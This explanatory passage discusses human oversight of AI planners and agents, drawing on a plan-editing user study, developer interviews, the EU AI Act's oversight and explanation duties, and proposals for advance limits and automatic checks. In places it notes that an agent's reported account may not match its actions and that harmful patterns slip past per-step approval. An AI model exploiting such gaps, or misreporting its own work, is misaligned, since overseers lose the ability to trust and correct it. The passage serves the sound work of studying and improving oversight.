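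The explanation also leaves out consequences that nobody has asked about. Suppose the corridor passes a room where students are taking an exam, and the model has no fact for noise. The plan passes every check, and a reviewer who is thinking about the lab may not ask about anything else. A summary of the whole policy would also leave out the noise, because it uses only the concepts in the vocabulary. A reviewer who pictures the route might still remember the exam, which is a good reason to have a person read the plan.

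### Can people improve an agent's plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people review plans. The study gave 248 people an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm and paying off a credit card. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from 2023, and acted in a simulation. It first wrote a plan in numbered sentences, then turned each main step into a single action with details such as a time or an amount.

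The researchers divided people into four groups of 60 to 64 by varying who controlled each stage:

- **Planning** was either automatic, or people could add, delete, rewrite and split steps.
- **Execution** was either automatic, or people approved each action, gave feedback on it, or chose the action and its details themselves.

Participants earned a bonus of 5 pence for every good plan and every correct result. Three tasks came with flawed plans and three with correct ones. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered the whole request in full detail.

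| Task | Original plan | Plans after editing | Correct results, fully automatic | Correct results, people involved in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |
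| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, mostly because people introduced errors into correct plans. Only the currency plan improved. Its original version combined two transactions in one step, and the assistant skipped one of them because it could perform only one action per step. Although the tutorial had explained this rule and the interface had a button for splitting a step, only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan ended up with the right result. Across all six tasks, the share of correct results didn't differ significantly between the groups.

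People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. When asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, those who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed and correct ones equally often, about 87% of the time when the reported rates are averaged. This comparison slightly overstates the problem, because the credit card plan counted as flawed but usually led to the right result. The currency plan is a clearer case, since 80–89% of people trusted it even though it never worked without editing.

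Reviewing the plan also can't prevent mistakes the assistant makes later. Of 717 cases with a top-rated plan, 235 (about a third) ended with a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the assistant either filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. On the Japan trip, it often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action got the right result about 22% of the time, compared with 3–6% for those who didn't, but most still missed the error.

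Today's models would make far fewer of these mistakes, so the success rates are out of date. The finding about editing may matter more as plans improve, because an edit is then less likely to fix a mistake and more likely to introduce one. The study may also understate the harm, since the researchers excluded four participants who each produced more than three poor plans. But people might be more careful with their own money than with a simulated bank account.

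The study didn't test a symbolic interface. People edited sentences and saw the actual actions only during execution, so they couldn't tell in advance what an edit would do. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action next to each step during planning. If the task had a symbolic model, software could have rejected the currency plan before anyone read it, because a single transaction doesn't reach the goal.

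### How experienced developers oversee agents

Professionals who use agents every day have more practice than the participants in that study. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers about their work with agents that write and change code on their own. They found four forms of oversight:

| Form of oversight | What developers do | Main difficulty |
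|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Set permissions and standing instructions before giving the agent a task | They know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control |
| Co-planning | Draft a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | They can't tell in advance how much detail the agent needs |
| Real-time monitoring | Watch logs and reasoning traces, and pause the agent | The agent's account may not match what it does |
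| Post hoc review | Read the finished code and run tests | The code is unfamiliar, and each fix means reviewing it again |

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When developers did notice a problem during a run, they could stop the agent, but correcting it was often unreliable. One said that an agent given the right information partway through didn't get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

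To save time, the developers took shortcuts when reviewing the results. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and file changes for anything that looked odd. In unfamiliar areas, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit".

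The first shortcut is risky if one system makes the plan and another carries it out. This was the setup in the study by He and colleagues, where a third of the top-rated plans led to wrong results.

Dhanorkar and colleagues present their study as exploratory. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study records how developers describe their work and doesn't measure how many errors they catch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before agents could finish tasks that take a person a day or more. Watching an agent in real time might matter more for tasks that long.

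### Attention, speed and scale

Reviewing more steps takes more time. In the study by He and colleagues, people who took part in both stages needed so much longer for the six tasks that the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the planned 30. These participants also found the work more demanding and were less confident in the results.

Reviewing takes up much more of a person's time when an agent works all day. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) describes an imaginary secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a professor. If it handles 40 an hour and the professor spends one minute checking each, checking takes 40 minutes of every hour, which defeats the purpose of having the agent.

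People faced with a stream of requests tend to stop reading them closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this approval fatigue. They also point to the growing volume of material an overseer has to follow: the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it uses and what those tools return. Much of this appears faster than anyone can read it.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, long use of automation also weakens the skills that oversight needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators lose practice as a system takes over more of their work, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. Someone who has approved Fetch's routes for a year may no longer remember which corridors are narrow. The paper argues a position and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't show how quickly this happens with planners.

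Even an attentive reviewer can't catch some harms by checking one step at a time. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a professor's secretary agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would have approved each refusal but would object to the pattern.

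Developers can use other AI systems to do some of the reviewing, but then someone has to check those systems. In the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities in AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee their AI, and that people may struggle to verify the result.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and override, reverse or disregard that output. Symbolic explanations could help people interpret output and notice some anomalies, but explanations alone don't protect people from over-reliance, as the experiment on false trust showed.

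Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, even if a person made the final decision. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, except safety components in critical infrastructure.

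Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Human oversight of uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts (Article 14) | 2 August 2028 |
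| Explanation of individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |

The first two dates come from the amended *Article 113* and match the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The third follows from the Act's general starting date, since Article 86 isn't among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendments didn't change the dates of any other duties.

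People already have a legal right to an explanation, but it may have little practical effect so far. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a transitional rule under which high-risk systems already in use before the new dates are covered by the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this rule would also exclude almost every Annex III system in use today from Article 86. The rules that define which systems are high-risk also don't apply until December 2027. The courts will have to decide how these provisions fit together.

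Many planners will never fall under either article. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, and that AI agents don't automatically count as high-risk. A robot that carries parcels probably wouldn't, but a planner that assigns work to employees might, because Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists task allocation among the high-risk uses. If such a planner gave a driver the night route, the driver could ask why. A contrastive explanation might be that only two drivers have a permit for that route and the other one is on leave. The driver could check both facts and object if either was wrong.

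Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because agents are meant to work largely without people. A right to override an agent is of little use to someone who learns of its action an hour later.

### Setting limits in advance

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the work of oversight to before and after the agent acts. The person writes down the conditions under which the agent may work, lets it run, inspects the record and revises the conditions. For Fetch, the four parts of such a document might be:

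- **Purposes:** deliver parcels, urgent ones first.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never enter the lab or carry anything out of the building.
- **Considerations:** avoid disturbing people who are working.
- **Escalation triggers:** stop and ask if the corridor is blocked or a parcel is damaged.

With a shared symbolic language, software can enforce some of this directly. Purposes become goals and priorities, and boundaries become constraints. The person can write the constraints in temporal logic or state them in a sentence that software translates. Triggers need concepts such as "parcel damaged" and classifiers that reliably detect them.

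Considerations are the hardest part to put into symbols. Baum and colleagues argue that the same fact can count for an action in one situation and against it in another, so no list of rules can be complete. For example, the secretary agent may decline requests from journalists, but not if the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator. Someone has to think of each such exception and add a rule for it. Inspecting the record afterwards is therefore an essential part of the proposal. If the record uses the concepts "student" and "meeting declined", the professor can count the refusals and see that most went to students.

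This approach can fail if people state the conditions badly, the software translates them badly, the agent doesn't follow them, or the inspection misses a violation. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account without an experiment. The interviews with developers suggest that some people already work this way, while others keep the default settings.

### Checking plans automatically

A program doesn't get approval fatigue, because it applies the same checks to the thousandth plan as to the first, but it needs precisely defined actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, finds that named commands with specified inputs are the easiest actions to check. The receiving software can confirm who sent the command, test its preconditions, apply rules and keep a record. This is much harder when an agent does the same thing by clicking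 on a screen.

As in the pairing of a language model with a verifier, the guarantee covers only what the model of the task contains, so Fetch's route past the exam would pass the check. But checks that continue during execution can detect some errors in the model. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the observed state of the world with the objective instead of asking the agent whether it succeeded. Suppose that, according to the model, Fetch is now beyond the fire door, but the camera shows it in front of a closed one. The software can stop the robot and report that the fact "fire door open" was false. Since the report uses the same words as the explanation, the reviewer knows which fact to correct. The camera can also be wrong, so the report is best treated as a reason to check the door.

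Automatic checks leave people with the smaller but harder job of judging whether the goal, the rules and the recorded facts are right.

### Reviewing only the risky steps

People could also review only the steps that could do serious harm. Suppose Fetch makes 400 moves a day, and in six of them it hands a parcel to an outside courier. A reviewer could give those six their full attention and let the robot make the other 394 on its own.

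A symbolic model can help find these steps. For each action, the software can use the planner to look for a way to restore the previous state, and send the action to a reviewer if there is none. Fetch can undo a wrong turn by driving back, but no action in the model can bring the parcel back once the courier has left. The test can be wrong if the model is wrong or incomplete. For example, it would treat driving past the exam as reversible because the model has no fact for the disturbance.

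Drawing attention to risk doesn't guarantee a better review. He and colleagues had a small group rate the tasks for risk before the main study, and the currency exchange was in the riskier half. Most participants in the main study still trusted the plan for it. A reviewer also needs to know what could go wrong with a step, and an explanation can help by naming the conditions the step depends on, such as "the courier is the one who was booked".

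Asking a person to approve only the risky steps also misses harm that builds up gradually. The secretary agent's refusals would never reach the professor for approval, because turning down one student is neither risky nor hard to reverse.
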